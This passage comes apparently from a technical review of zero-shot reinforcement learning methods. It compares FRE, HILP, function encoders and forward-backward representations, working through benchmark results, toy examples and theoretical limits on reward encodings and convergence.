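Frans and colleagues tested FRE on the Walker and Cheetah. They also tested it in two simulated environments called AntMaze, where a four-legged robot moves around a large maze, and Kitchen, where a robot arm performs seven tasks, such as opening a microwave. FB and successor features received 5,120 labelled states per task, compared with 32 for FRE. The scores run from 0 to 100.

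| Test | FRE | FB | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, reach a goal | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| AntMaze, move in a given direction | 55 | 5 | 7 |
| AntMaze, follow hand-designed paths | 64 | 47 | 18 |
| Kitchen | 66 | 3 | 1 |
| Walker, reach a goal | 94 | 58 | 100 |
| Cheetah, reach a goal | 58 | 1 | 0 |
| Walker, move at a given speed | 34 | 64 | 38 |
| Cheetah, move at a given speed | 20 | 51 | 25 |

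Averaged over AntMaze, Kitchen and the two robots, FRE scored 57, FB 24 and successor features 18. These gaps overstate what the reward encoding contributed. FRE learned its policy with IQL, while the other two used a different algorithm. An agent that practised only goal-reaching with IQL, without a reward encoder, scored 40 on the AntMaze goals and 59 in Kitchen. Most of FRE's lead on those tasks could therefore come from IQL and goal practice. Frans and colleagues also included the goal itself in the encoder's sample for each goal-reaching reward, and 32 random states would almost never contain it.

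FRE did clearly worse than FB on the speed tasks. Frans and colleagues had added the robot's speed to the states that the encoder received, so missing information can't explain the gap.

The better evidence for the role of training rewards comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Frans and colleagues trained AntMaze agents on every combination of the three reward families, keeping the total amount of training constant.

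| Training rewards | Reach a goal | Move in a direction | Follow a path | Average over all AntMaze tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 66 | 7 | 8 | 26 |
| Linear only | 6 | 56 | 51 | 32 |
| Networks only | 24 | −7 | 65 | 25 |
| Goals and linear | 54 | 67 | 56 | 47 |
| Goals and networks | 52 | 5 | 59 | 34 |
| Linear and networks | 8 | 48 | 59 | 32 |
| All three | 49 | 55 | 64 | 47 |

(The average also includes a test with rewards from a noise generator, on which every agent scored between 11 and 24.)

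The reward for moving in a given direction is linear in the robot's velocity. Every agent that trained on linear rewards scored at least 48 on this task, and no other agent scored above 7. Goal-reaching shows the same pattern: agents that trained on goals scored at least 49, and the rest scored at most 24. The path tasks belong to none of the three families of training rewards, yet the agent that trained only on random networks scored 65 on them. So training can also carry over to separately designed rewards.

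The table only partly supports Frans and colleagues' conclusion that performance improves smoothly as the training rewards become more diverse. Adding random networks to goals and linear rewards left the average at 47, and the agent trained only on goals was the best at reaching them. Variety helped when it added a reward family that the tests required, but with a fixed training budget it also left less training for each family.

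Two other experiments show that performance falls as the test reward becomes less similar to the training rewards. Di Ventura and colleagues trained agents on four tasks in their four-room grid, where they could calculate every error exactly. For both FB and universal successor features, the learned representation was less accurate when the test reward was farther from the nearest training reward.

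Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar decline in agents that could interact with the environment. Each agent gathered experience for one main reward, such as running at a set speed, but also learned from variations on that reward. Learning from the variations raised the average score on the alternative objectives from 0.26 to 0.58 without further training. The benefit shrank as the requested behaviour moved further from the main task. The data are a likely cause here, since an agent that always runs at one speed records little about other speeds.

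FRE influenced later work but did not become the standard method. *Dual-Force* (2025) uses its encoder to learn diverse behaviours from offline data. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes FRE's encoding as a separate preprocessing step and instead infers both rewards and policies from learned successor measures. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) lists FB, HILP and a method called PSM as the usual strong baselines, but not FRE.

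### Training rewards from travel times

HILP (Hilbert foundation policies) derives its training rewards from the environment instead of a hand-written list. In *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024) assume that any finite task code must favour some tasks over others. They choose to favour long-distance movement because it is usually harder to learn than local behaviour.

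HILP first learns a map φ that places states in a space where distance means travel time:

‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ = the smallest number of steps from s to g.

The agent learns these distances from recorded paths, by treating each step before the goal as a cost of 1. It then draws random directions z of length 1 and trains a policy for each with the reward

r(s, s′) = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the distance the agent has covered in direction z, so the best policy travels as far in that direction as it can. In a straight corridor, φ can be the position counted in steps, so there are only two directions, and the two policies head for opposite ends.

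For a new reward, least squares finds the z that fits it best. To reach a known goal g, the agent needs no labels and points z from φ(s) towards φ(g) at every step. Park and colleagues report better overall results than FB on ExORL with a variant that rewards the agent's position relative to the average state instead of its latest movement.

They also prove that the goal-reaching policy is optimal if 4ε + δ < 1, where ε is the largest error in any learned distance, measured in steps, and δ is the most that the agent's movements deviate from the ideal direction. Even with perfect movement, this guarantee requires every distance to be accurate to within a quarter of a step.

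Some environments can't meet this condition. Suppose four rooms A, B, C and D form a ring, and moving to a neighbouring room takes one step. A and C are two steps apart, and B and D are each one step from both, so B and D must each lie exactly halfway between A and C. The map therefore puts B and D at the same point, although they are two steps apart. One-way routes are another problem, because a distance in this space is the same in both directions. *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (2026), which develops the idea of learned travel times further, identifies this lack of direction as a gap in HILP.

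These errors do limited damage because HILP uses the map only to define the training rewards and learns the policy from real transitions. A distorted map changes which rewards the agent trains on, but the agent still learns how the environment responds.

### Codes for combinations of known rewards

Function encoders come with a guarantee about certain unseen rewards. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) train 100 functions whose weighted sums reproduce the training rewards. The weights for a reward serve as its code, and the agent estimates each weight by averaging the product of the reward and the corresponding function over the labelled states.

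This calculation is linear, so the code for a sum of two rewards is the sum of their codes. If the functions reproduce two training rewards exactly, they also reproduce any weighted sum of the two, even one that never appeared in training. This does not guarantee the right behaviour, because the best policy for a sum of two rewards can differ completely from the best policy for either. The agent still has to generalise from the policies it learned in training.

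Ingebrand and colleagues' experiments do not settle whether their agent can generalise to unseen rewards. It learned faster than FB and achieved better results in the multi-goal version of Ms. Pacman, but its training set included all the reward functions. *Function Encoders* (2025) later tested transfer to new functions directly, but on problems that do not involve learning a policy, such as image classification and predicting how a system moves.

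### The best policies for a given prior

FRE's three families are informed guesses about which rewards will be useful. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, reverses the problem by fixing a prior and asking which codes and policies would then be best. The measure is the return that a researcher would report after testing the agent on many tasks from the prior:

expected return = average, over rewards r from the prior, of the return of policy π_z on r, where z is the code for r.

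The zero-shot loss is the negative of this quantity. Researchers had not usually trained on it directly because they did not know the distribution of test tasks. Ollivier proves that direct training is possible for several priors that assume very little about those tasks.

The first result is that the best policy for a code is the optimal policy for the average of all the rewards with that code, each weighted by its probability. This is because a fixed policy's return is its visits multiplied by the reward, so its average return over several rewards equals its return on their average.

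In the environment with three states, suppose that two equally likely rewards share a code. Reward A gives 2 in s0, 3 in s1 and 0 in s2, while reward B gives 2, 0 and 3. Their average is 2, 1.5 and 1.5, so the best shared policy stays in s0 and gets a return of 20 under either reward. An agent that could tell the rewards apart would get 30 each time, by moving to s1 for A and to s2 for B.

The second result applies to codes that are linear in the reward, as in successor features and FB. Let φ be the features and z the weights that fit a reward by least squares. Under a white-noise prior, in which the reward in every state is an independent random number, the average of all rewards with code z is φ(s) · z. The part of the reward that the features can't express is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to zero. Training the policy on φ(s) · z is therefore the best choice for this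 prior, and successor features implicitly assume the prior by training this way.

The features themselves can then be trained for the same objective, since the expected return becomes

1/(1 − γ) × average of φ(s) · z over random z and over the states s that π_z visits.

Here z follows a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the features' covariance. Training alternates between improving each policy for the reward φ(s) · z and adjusting the features to increase φ(s) · z in the states that policy visits. This avoids having to generate a white-noise reward, which would be impossible in a continuous space. VISR, a 2019 method meant to produce diverse behaviours, already used almost the same procedure, although it was not derived from test performance.

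Ollivier extends the approach to three other priors. The table describes what each one favours. The first two rows assume that there is only one feature, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that the discount is close to 1.

| Prior | Typical reward | What the prior favours |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | An independent random number in each state | Checking the reward in two states, then going to the better one and staying |
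| Dirichlet | Random, but similar in successive states | The same behaviour, with the two states further apart |
| Goal-reaching | A reward in one random state | Features that tell all states apart, and policies that go to the goal |
| Scattered | Positive or negative rewards in several random states | Features that can detect a reward anywhere, and policies that weigh several goals |

The behaviour in the first row is narrow, but under white noise it is the best use of a single number because rewards elsewhere are unpredictable. Under the Dirichlet prior, neighbouring states have similar rewards, so checking a distant second state provides more information. Smoother rewards therefore do not guarantee smoother features. Each policy is optimal for some particular reward rather than a compromise across several, and if it can reach the state where that reward is highest, it goes there and stays.

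Ollivier considers such narrow features undesirable and takes them as a sign that these priors differ from the tasks people care about. One remedy is to mix priors, which only requires alternating between their training updates. FRE's combination of goals and dense random rewards is one such mixture, though Ollivier notes that nobody knows how sensitive the results are to the random networks' design. Another remedy is to penalise variation in return between tasks, to discourage very poor results on some tasks even when the average is good. The theory does not establish how well either remedy works in practice, and Ollivier says the benefit of mixing is "currently unclear".

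Ollivier, who helped invent FB, concludes that there is no reason to expect it to be optimal when the prior is known. FB is trained to represent the long-term dynamics of many policies, whether or not the likely tasks depend on them. That could still help when nobody can write down a good prior.

### When different rewards share a code

The main objection to this view is that a short code can't distinguish all rewards. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that a reward function can contain more information than any list of d numbers. Some different rewards must therefore share a code, so the agent treats them identically.

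Di Ventura and colleagues give an error bound for what they call direct methods, which learn the best Q-values for each code without first learning visits. They include FRE and HILP in this group. Let r be a new reward with code z, and let r̃ be any reward with the same code. Then

error of the learned Q-values on r ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × (largest difference between r and r̃) + error of the learned Q-values on r̃.

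Each error is the largest over all states and actions, and the full bound uses the r̃ that gives the smallest right-hand side. The bound holds because changing the reward by at most c at every step changes the best return by at most c/(1 − γ), and the two errors add up.

In the inequality, r̃ can be r itself, which makes the two sides equal, so the inequality alone does not show that direct methods fail. The bound is informative when r̃ is a reward on which the agent has trained well, because it then limits the extra error caused by any difference between r and r̃. With FRE's discount of 0.88, the multiplier is about 8. If a new reward shares a code with a well-learned one and never differs from it by more than 0.1, the extra error is at most about 0.8.

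This supports the idea that agents generalise to similar rewards, but only for one kind of similarity. Two goal-reaching rewards differ by 1 at the goals, even when the goals are adjacent. The bound then allows an extra error of about 8, as large as the whole range of possible values.

The objection is serious mainly because the code compresses rewards, so two different rewards can share one code. In the example, moving to s1 is worth 30 under reward A and nothing under reward B. If A and B share a code, the agent can store only one value for that move, so the value will be wrong by at least 15 for one of them. Di Ventura and colleagues expect such errors to grow as the code compresses rewards more heavily.

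Supporters of designed priors largely accept this, but reply that serving every reward equally well is not a realistic goal. In Ollivier's words, the "full point" of zero-shot learning is to decide which rewards to lump together. Some lumping doesn't reduce performance at all. For example, doubling a reward doesn't change the best policy, so an agent that confuses the two rewards still acts perfectly. Lumping unlikely rewards together also reduces average performance only a little. Ingebrand and colleagues add that small changes in a reward usually change the best policy only slightly, although they acknowledge that it sometimes changes abruptly.

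The reply is reasonable, but it only partly holds for FRE. FRE's encoder learns to predict rewards, not to identify which policy they require. It can therefore use capacity to separate rewards that require the same behaviour, while merging others whose small differences require different behaviour. The reply also depends on a prior that covers the real tasks. Frans and colleagues describe their choice of prior as "somewhat ad hoc" and do not know whether a generally best prior exists.

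A broad prior can also require a lot of training. Besides FB-type agents, Grigsby and colleagues tested meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to new ones from a few episodes. In their grid of random rewards, the meta-learning agents needed many training rewards before they could handle new ones. FB-type agents did not, as long as the grid stayed the same, because their design already links visits to values. Training on similar rewards clearly helps, but this comparison suggests that an agent can need much less of it when its representation separates the environment from the reward.

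## The case that no finite representation can serve every reward

FB could handle new rewards in that grid with little practice because it had learned where each policy leads. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) question whether FB can learn this exactly. They argue that an exact representation needs at least one dimension for every state-action pair, and that training may not converge to an exact one even with enough dimensions. They propose a simpler method, one-step FB, which trains more reliably but no longer guarantees the best policy.

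### Counting the dimensions

The argument about dimensions uses the rank of a table, which is the largest number of independent rows it contains. Rows are independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. In FB, every row of estimated visits is a weighted sum of the same d lists of numbers, one for each component of B, so the table's rank can't exceed d.

In the toy environment, under the policy that stays in s0 for ever, the discounted visits to s0, s1 and s2 starting from s0 are (10, 0, 0) for staying, (0, 10, 0) for moving to s1 and (0, 0, 10) for moving to s2. These vectors are linearly independent, so the matrix they form has rank 3. A representation with d = 2 can only combine two vectors. If those are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), it can represent both moves exactly, but every combination has a 0 for s0, so it can't represent staying.

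Zheng and colleagues show that the same problem arises in every finite environment. They count visits to pairs of state and action, starting with the present pair, so that a reward can also depend on the action. Let P hold the probabilities of passing from each pair to each other pair in one step under some policy. Let I be the table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which counts the present visit. The recursion for visits is then

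M = I + γPM, which rearranges to (I − γP)M = I.

The second form shows that M has an inverse, I − γP, so its rows are linearly independent. An exact representation therefore needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. Touati and Ollivier had already proved that this many is enough, so it is the exact minimum. The minimum is 9 in the toy environment, 416 in the four-room grid with 104 states and 4 actions, and infinite in a continuous space. A larger neural network doesn't help in the continuous case, because the limit comes from the length of the vectors that F and B return.

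The threshold is lower for rewards that depend only on the state the agent enters, though it still grows with the size of the environment. Three dimensions are enough in the toy environment, as the earlier construction of B showed, and 104 are enough in the grid.

### What "some rewards" leaves open

B turns a reward, which has one number for every state-action pair, into a task vector of d numbers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that if d is less than the number of pairs, the error in the predicted Q-values can be arbitrarily large. Some non-zero rewards must then produce a task vector of zeros, so the agent predicts that every Q-value is 0, although the true optimal Q-values are not all 0. Multiplying such a reward by 1,000 multiplies the true values by 1,000 but leaves the prediction at 0.

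For example, if B has one component for s1 and another for s2 but none for s0, a reward of 1 in s0 and 0 elsewhere gives a task vector of zeros. Staying in s0 forever is worth 10, but the agent predicts 0. Raising the reward in s0 to 1,000 raises the error to 10,000.

The error in this example can grow arbitrarily large only because the reward can. The agent behaves in exactly the same way in both cases. If no reward exceeds 1 in magnitude, the error can't exceed 10.

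An error in the Q-values also need not lead to a bad action. B might fail to represent a reward that is the same in every state, but the agent would lose nothing, because all policies would earn the same. Touati and Ollivier used this in an extended version of FB, which adds to the visit equation a term that depends on the state but not on the action. The d dimensions then only have to represent the differences between actions, which are all the agent needs to choose one.

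With this extension, two numbers are enough to find the best policy for any reward on the toy environment's three states, one fewer than before. The rewards 1, 0 and −1 were outside the span of the two features for s1 and s2. Subtracting 1 from each gives 0, −1 and −2, which the features can express, and the agent correctly stays in s0.

A task vector with one number (d = 1) is not enough, because some reward that varies between states has a task vector of 0, and so does its negative. The agent must act identically for both, yet the best state to stay in under one reward is the worst under the other. By the same reasoning, if the agent can reach every state and stay there, a task vector that is linear in the reward, as in FB, needs at least n − 1 numbers for n states. The impossibility therefore applies to behaviour as well as Q-values.

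Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SUAF*, find a matching limit for a single fixed policy. The effect of the current action on later visits has rank at most the number of states minus one. If the reward can depend on the action, compressing the immediate reward along with the later ones keeps the worst-case error above a fixed positive level until d reaches the number of states times (the number of actions minus one), which is 6 in the toy environment. Computing the immediate reward directly from the reward function removes this minimum error, and 2 dimensions are enough.

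These results don't show how common poorly represented rewards are. If the reward in each of the grid's 104 states were an independent random number, 50 features would capture on average 50/104, or 48 per cent, of the reward's squared size. With a million equally common states, they would capture 0.005 per cent. When there are many states, a small set of features therefore loses nearly everything about most mathematically possible rewards. But few people would want to maximise a random reward, so the practical question is whether useful rewards are easier to represent.

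### Whether smoothness makes a short list enough

The clock-face example gives some reason for optimism, because it shows that good actions for a limited set of tasks don't require an exact successor measure. Two numbers per state were enough to reach any of 12 positions, far fewer than the rank condition requires. The condition doesn't apply there because F · B is the cosine of an angle rather than a count of visits.

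Touati and Ollivier expect FB to learn smooth rewards first, because smooth functions make up the largest components of the successor measure. They admit they have no rigorous proof of this, partly because all the policies share one B.

In *Shift Before You Learn*, Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere (2025) found that a few components cannot describe most of the successor measure when it counts visits from the present step onward. Counting the present visit distinguishes each state-action pair from every other, and no short list of components can summarise those distinctions. The remaining visits were easier to compress when the count left out the first few steps. In a maze with a finite number of positions, goal-reaching policies based on a compressed successor measure performed best when the count skipped some early steps. The version of FB that Touati, Rapin and Ollivier tested in 2022 already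 skips one step, because it starts counting at the next state.

This supports the case for short lists, but only for policies under which the agent's starting position gradually stops predicting where it will be. In Dubail and colleagues' theory, the number of steps to skip depends on how quickly the agent's position becomes unpredictable within its part of the environment. This happens quickly when the agent moves at random, but FB also has to represent goal-directed policies, under which the agent's position may stay predictable for longer.

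On the clock face, for example, the position of an agent that always moves one hour forwards still determines where it started, given the number of steps taken. Skipping the first steps when counting visits only rotates the pattern of visits around the dial, without changing the strengths of its 12 components. With a discount of 0.9, the largest component has a strength of 10, and the other eleven range from 2.0 down to 0.5. Leaving out most of these components would lose a substantial part of the pattern.

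A further difficulty is that FB must fit every policy with the same B. A policy that goes to one state and stays there is easy to summarise on its own, because nearly all its visits are to that state, but policies with different goals need different summaries. Dubail and colleagues' results concern one policy at a time, so they don't show that a short B can serve every policy.

### Why the usual convergence proof fails

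Even with enough dimensions, training has to find the right F and B. Ordinary Q-learning is guaranteed to find the right Q-values in finite environments. It repeatedly replaces its table of Q-values with a new one computed from the recursion. If two tables differ by at most 1 in any entry, then with a discount of 0.9 their replacements differ by at most 0.9. This makes the update a contraction. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a contraction leaves only one table unchanged, and that repeated updates approach that table quickly.

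FB's update is not a contraction, because F determines the policy, which in turn determines the visits F must predict. Zheng and colleagues prove this by rotating F and B together, which leaves every product F · B unchanged but can change the policy.

In the toy environment, let the task vector z be (0, 1, 2), and suppose that F in s0 is currently (10, 0, 0) for staying, (0, 10, 0) for moving to s1, and (0, 0, 10) for moving to s2. F · z is then 0 for staying, 10 for moving to s1 and 20 for moving to s2, so the policy moves to s2. If every number in F and B shifts one place to the right, with the last number moving to the front, the estimated visits stay the same because F and B have changed together. But z has not changed, so the values of F · z become 10, 20 and 0, and the policy moves to s1. After one update, the estimated visits for staying are (1, 0, 9) in the original version and (1,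 9, 0) in the shifted one. A contraction would keep identical tables identical, so this update is not a contraction.

Zheng and colleagues say that this rules out only the standard proof that FB converges, and that whether it does remains an open problem. The shifted version is harmless in itself, since it assigns the same policies to different task vectors.

The circular dependence between F and the policy also does not rule out a convergence guarantee by itself. In Q-learning, the Q-values determine the policy whose value they estimate, but the algorithm still converges because the policy maximises the same number that the update changes. With fixed φ, each task vector stands for a fixed reward, so successor features inherit this guarantee if the agent stores a separate value for every state, action and task vector. In FB, the reward that a task vector represents changes during training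 because B changes.

### The three-state experiment

Zheng and colleagues tested convergence in the same three-state environment as the toy example, with a discount of 0.9. They gave FB all 9 dimensions and calculated the visits of its current policy exactly, so neither compression nor noisy data could explain a failure. They trained FB for 100,000 steps and measured the remaining errors on 1,000 random task vectors. They then trained one-step FB, which learns only the visits of one fixed policy, here one that picks actions at random.

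| Measure | FB | One-step FB |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the visits, each divided by ρ | 0.04 | at most 0.0000001 |
| Difference between the learned policy and its target (KL divergence) | 0.01 | at most 0.0000001 |
| Squared error when the reward is rescaled or shifted | 0.0001 | 0.000000005 |

The last row uses a property of exact solutions. Doubling a reward, or adding a constant to it, leaves the best policy unchanged, so F should stay the same and the predicted Q-values should change in a known way.

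One-step FB reached these small errors within 40,000 steps. FB's errors remained when Zheng and colleagues changed the learning rate, the policy's randomness and the network design. The errors also remained under FB's usual training loss, and in a second environment with five states in a ring and some random movement.

These results show that FB can fail to reach an exact solution even in a tiny environment, but not that its policies are poor. In Zheng and colleagues' formula, the error of 0.04 is a sum over 81 entries whose average value is 1, so a typical entry is off by only about 0.02.

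The comparison also favours one-step FB because its task is much easier. It has to fit one fixed table of 81 numbers, based on the random policy's visits rather than the best policy's. FB has to fit a different table for every task vector. Touati and Ollivier point out that the exact F is not continuous. When two actions are nearly tied, a tiny change in the reward can change which one is best and send the agent somewhere very different. Such jumps may be hard for a neural network to fit, whether or not its training is circular.

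The rescaling test has a weakness too. Zheng and colleagues trained FB with a policy that favours better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones. Doubling the reward makes such a policy choose the best action more often, which changes how often it visits each state. Even a perfect F for this policy would therefore fail the test slightly.

### Improving the data policy once

One-step FB changes the original algorithm by removing the task vector from F's inputs and taking the next action in the training loss from the dataset instead of the learned policy. F and B therefore learn which states the data-collecting policy goes on to visit. For a new reward, the agent computes z as before, and F(s, a) · z estimates the data-collecting policy's Q-values. A task-conditioned policy, trained in advance, picks the action with the highest estimate.

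Researchers call this one step of policy improvement. If the estimates are exact, the new policy is at least as good as the data policy, but it may not be the best one. The toy agent that stored only the visits of the policy heading for s2 also took only one step. Under the rewards 1, 0 and −1, it moved to s1 and earned nothing, although staying for ever is worth 10. A second step would find the best policy, because staying once and then moving to s1 is worth 1. Zheng and colleagues accept that their method loses FB's guarantee of optimality because it takes only one step.

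They compared it with FB and five other methods in ten domains. The first four rows of the table give returns out of 1,000 (250 for Jaco, a robot arm that reaches for targets), and the rest give the percentage of successful attempts. Among the other five methods, ICVF learns features by predicting which states an agent with a given goal will reach, and TD-JEPA learns features that predict the features of later states.

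| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 (ICVF) |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 (ICVF) |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 (ICVF) |
| Jaco | 10 | 22 | 23 (ICVF) |
| Large AntMaze | 25% | 30% | 34% (HILP) |
| AntMaze with teleporters | 16% | 11% | 29% (ICVF) |
| Moving a cube | 2% | 3% | 30% (HILP) |
| Drawer, window and cube | 6% | 8% | 19% (HILP) |
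| Moving a cube, from images | 12% | 14% | 13% (TD-JEPA) |
| Drawer, window and cube, from images | 13% | 16% | 11% (TD-JEPA) |

One-step FB beat FB in eight domains, and its score averaged 1.4 times FB's. Most of that advantage comes from Quadruped and Jaco. Without them, the average ratio is about 1.2. The gain was larger than the variation between training runs only on those two and Cheetah. The Quadruped gain also depends on a weak result for FB. In Touati, Rapin and Ollivier's tests on data from the same exploration algorithm, FB's walking and standing scores were more than twice its average here.

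One-step FB did badly on the goal-reaching tasks in which the agent observes its own measurements instead of images. HILP was ten times as successful at moving a cube. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a reward for reaching a single goal gives one-step FB too little information, because the task vector then depends on the B vector of essentially one state. HILP and ICVF, by contrast, explicitly learn about distances to goals.

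These scores suggest that one-step FB loses little performance by giving up the guarantee of optimality, compared with FB as trained in practice. FB did better only on Walker and in the AntMaze with teleporters, both times by less than the variation between runs. But the scores don't show that better convergence explains one-step FB's gains. One-step FB also avoids the inflated estimates that FB can produce for actions missing from the data, because its training loss uses only recorded next actions. An experiment would have to separate these two effects to identify the cause.

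Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions in one-step FB from 25 to 512 in four of the domains. More dimensions did not consistently improve its scores, so other errors seem to matter more than a shortage of dimensions on these benchmarks. The test doesn't settle the question for FB, because FB must represent many policies and one-step FB represents only one.

Tang and colleagues prove that even a compressed representation of the data policy can support some improvement when the reward depends only on the state. The agent keeps the most important dimensions of how its actions affect which states it visits later. Unless those dimensions miss the reward entirely, the agent can improve its return by choosing the actions they favour slightly more often than the data policy does. But the guarantee covers only small changes to the data policy, so the improvement may also be small.

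## What is lost when a reward does not fit the learned features

When the features can't express a reward, the agent optimises a distorted version of it. The loss in performance depends on which states the distorted reward does not distinguish.

Suppose the toy environment has a single feature, equal to 0 in s0 and 1 in both s1 and s2, and the dataset contains the three states equally often. Least squares sets the weight z to bring the fitted reward, φ(s) · z, as close as possible to the true one. The fitted reward in s0 is always 0, so z is the average of the rewards in s1 and s2. For the rewards 0, 1 and 2, this average is 1.5, and the agent acts as if the rewards were 0, 1.5 and 1.5. These fitted rewards still make leaving s0 worthwhile, but they no longer distinguish s2 from s1, so the agent may move to s1 and earn 10 instead of 20.

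The result is worse with rewards of 0, 1 and −1. The rewards in s1 and s2 average 0, so every action looks equally good. The agent may move to s2 and get a return of −10, when moving to s1 would have given it 10.

| True rewards | Fitted rewards | Largest error in the fit | What the agent does | Most it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5 | Moves to s1 or s2 | 10 |
| 0, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Anything | 20 |
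| 0, 1, −2 | 0, −0.5, −0.5 | 1.5 | Stays | 10 |
| −3, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 3 | Moves to s1 or s2 | 0 |

The rewards −3, 1 and 1 have the largest error in the table, but the agent loses no return because leaving s0 is still the best choice. A poor fit therefore limits the performance that can be guaranteed, but the agent may do better than the guarantee.

### Three sources of error

Di Ventura and colleagues divide the possible loss into three parts. Reward error is the difference between the true reward and the fitted one. Approximation error comes from networks that have learned the wrong successor features or visits. Inference error arises when the agent can't find the best policy for a task, for example because it can only choose among a few stored policies.

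For successor features with stored policies, the loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the sum of three terms:

- **Inference:** the greatest length of φ(s), times the distance from z to the nearest stored task vector
- **Reward:** the largest difference between r(s) and φ(s) · z
- **Approximation:** the length of z, times the largest error in the learned successor features ψ

In the toy example, γ is 0.9, so the multiplier is 20. If the agent has an exact policy for every z, only the reward term of the limit remains. The limit is 10 for the rewards 0, 1 and 2, and 20 for the rewards 0, 1 and −1. Each equals the worst loss in the table for those rewards, so a smaller multiplier would sometimes give a limit below the actual loss. For the rewards −3, 1 and 1, the limit is 60 but the actual loss is 0.

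Di Ventura and colleagues' appendix omits the multiplier from the approximation term, but the toy example shows that it is needed. With one feature per state and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the true Q-values are 18 for staying in s0 and 20 for moving to s2. If the learned values are 19.1 and 18.9, each is off by only 1.1, but staying now has the higher value, so the agent stays at every step and earns 0 instead of 20. This loss of 20 is within the limit of 20 × 1.1 = 22.

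Universal successor features have no inference term because the agent can use the policy for z itself instead of the nearest stored one. But one network has to predict ψ for every task vector, which makes approximation error more likely.

FB's bound has no reward term. It adds the gap between F · B and the true visits to the errors in the learned F and B. FB also distorts rewards outside the span of B, and the bound lacks a reward term partly because it counts this loss as an error in the visits. Di Ventura and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of error are closely related.

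The division is also less clear for FB, because one of its inference terms compares F · B with the visits of the policy the agent follows. Suppose F · B correctly predicts that staying once and then moving to s2 gives 1, 0 and 9 visits, but a small learning error makes the agent stay for ever, so its real visits are 10, 0 and 0. The inference term is then large, although the original error was one of approximation.

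### Trading one error for another in four rooms

Di Ventura and colleagues measured the three parts in their grid of four rooms, with 104 states and a discount of 0.95. For successor features, they divided the grid into square blocks and gave each block a feature that is 1 inside that block and 0 elsewhere. Blocks of 4 by 4 cells give 9 features, blocks of 2 by 2 give 36, and single cells give 104.

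The test rewards follow a bell curve around a goal, with a standard deviation of 1.5 cells. A reward that peaks at 1 drops to about 0.14 three cells away. Large blocks give every cell in a block the same value, so the agent can find the right block but not the goal inside it.

Universal successor features and FB also need predictions for new task vectors. For these, Di Ventura and colleagues used a simple model that gives the most weight to the training tasks with the closest vectors. They calculated B directly, as the d patterns that best reproduce the visits of the training policies. The table shows how each error changed as d grew.

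| Method | Inference error | Reward error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features with stored policies | Rises, and dominates at large d | Falls to zero | Small |
| Universal successor features | None | Falls to zero | Larger, and rises |
| FB | Dominates, but falls | None | Larger, and rises |

The total was similar for all three methods. Finer features describe the reward better but also enlarge the space of task vectors, so a fixed number of stored policies covers that space more sparsely. This explains the rising inference error in the first row, and probably also the rising approximation error for the other two methods.

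This result shows that adding features has a downside, but not how large it is in practice. A neural network may generalise between tasks better than the simple model did. The errors are also worst cases over all states and actions, so methods with the same total error can earn different returns.

Tu and colleagues found a similar limit in a much larger environment. They trained HILP, the method based on travel times, in a medium-sized AntMaze with different numbers of features and the same number of labelled states. When they fitted the task vector by least squares, the success rate was 71 per cent with 25 features, 74 per cent with 50, 25 per cent with 200 and 9 per cent with 500. A better fitting method gave between 80 and 88 per cent at every size, so the larger sets of features still contained what the agent needed.

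### What different features preserve

Since adding features has drawbacks, it matters which differences between states the features capture. Touati and colleagues compared FB with ten versions of successor features. Some used random networks, some used autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct states, and some extracted the main patterns of movement from the recorded transitions.

**Laplacian features** keep the properties of a state that change slowly as the agent moves. Training reduces the average of ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖² over recorded transitions from s to s′. Giving every state the same features would make this average zero, so an orthonormality term like the one in FB forces the features to vary.

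The clock face with 12 positions shows what this method discards. Suppose the recorded agent moves one hour forwards or back at random. For a wave that completes one cycle around the dial, the squared change per step averages 0.27, compared with 1 for a wave with two cycles and 4 for one that changes sign every hour. With three features, the best solution is a constant and two one-cycle waves. These can describe a reward that favours one side of the dial. But if the reward is 1 at both 12 and 6 o'clock and 0 elsewhere, the two positions' contributions to each wave cancel. The fitted reward is then 1/6 everywhere, which gives the agent no reason to prefer any position.

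*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025), also by Ollivier, derives the features that maximise expected return on random goals, dense random rewards and scattered sparse rewards. The best features are the same for all three families, but generally not the Laplacian ones. In the simplest case, a deterministic environment with a discount close to 1, they are the main patterns in a reference policy's successor measure averaged with its time-reversed version. They depend on where the agent goes over many steps rather than one. When movement in both directions is equally likely, as on the clock face, the two sets of features are the same. The result assumes the agent stays close to the reference policy, so it may not hold for tasks that require very different behaviour.

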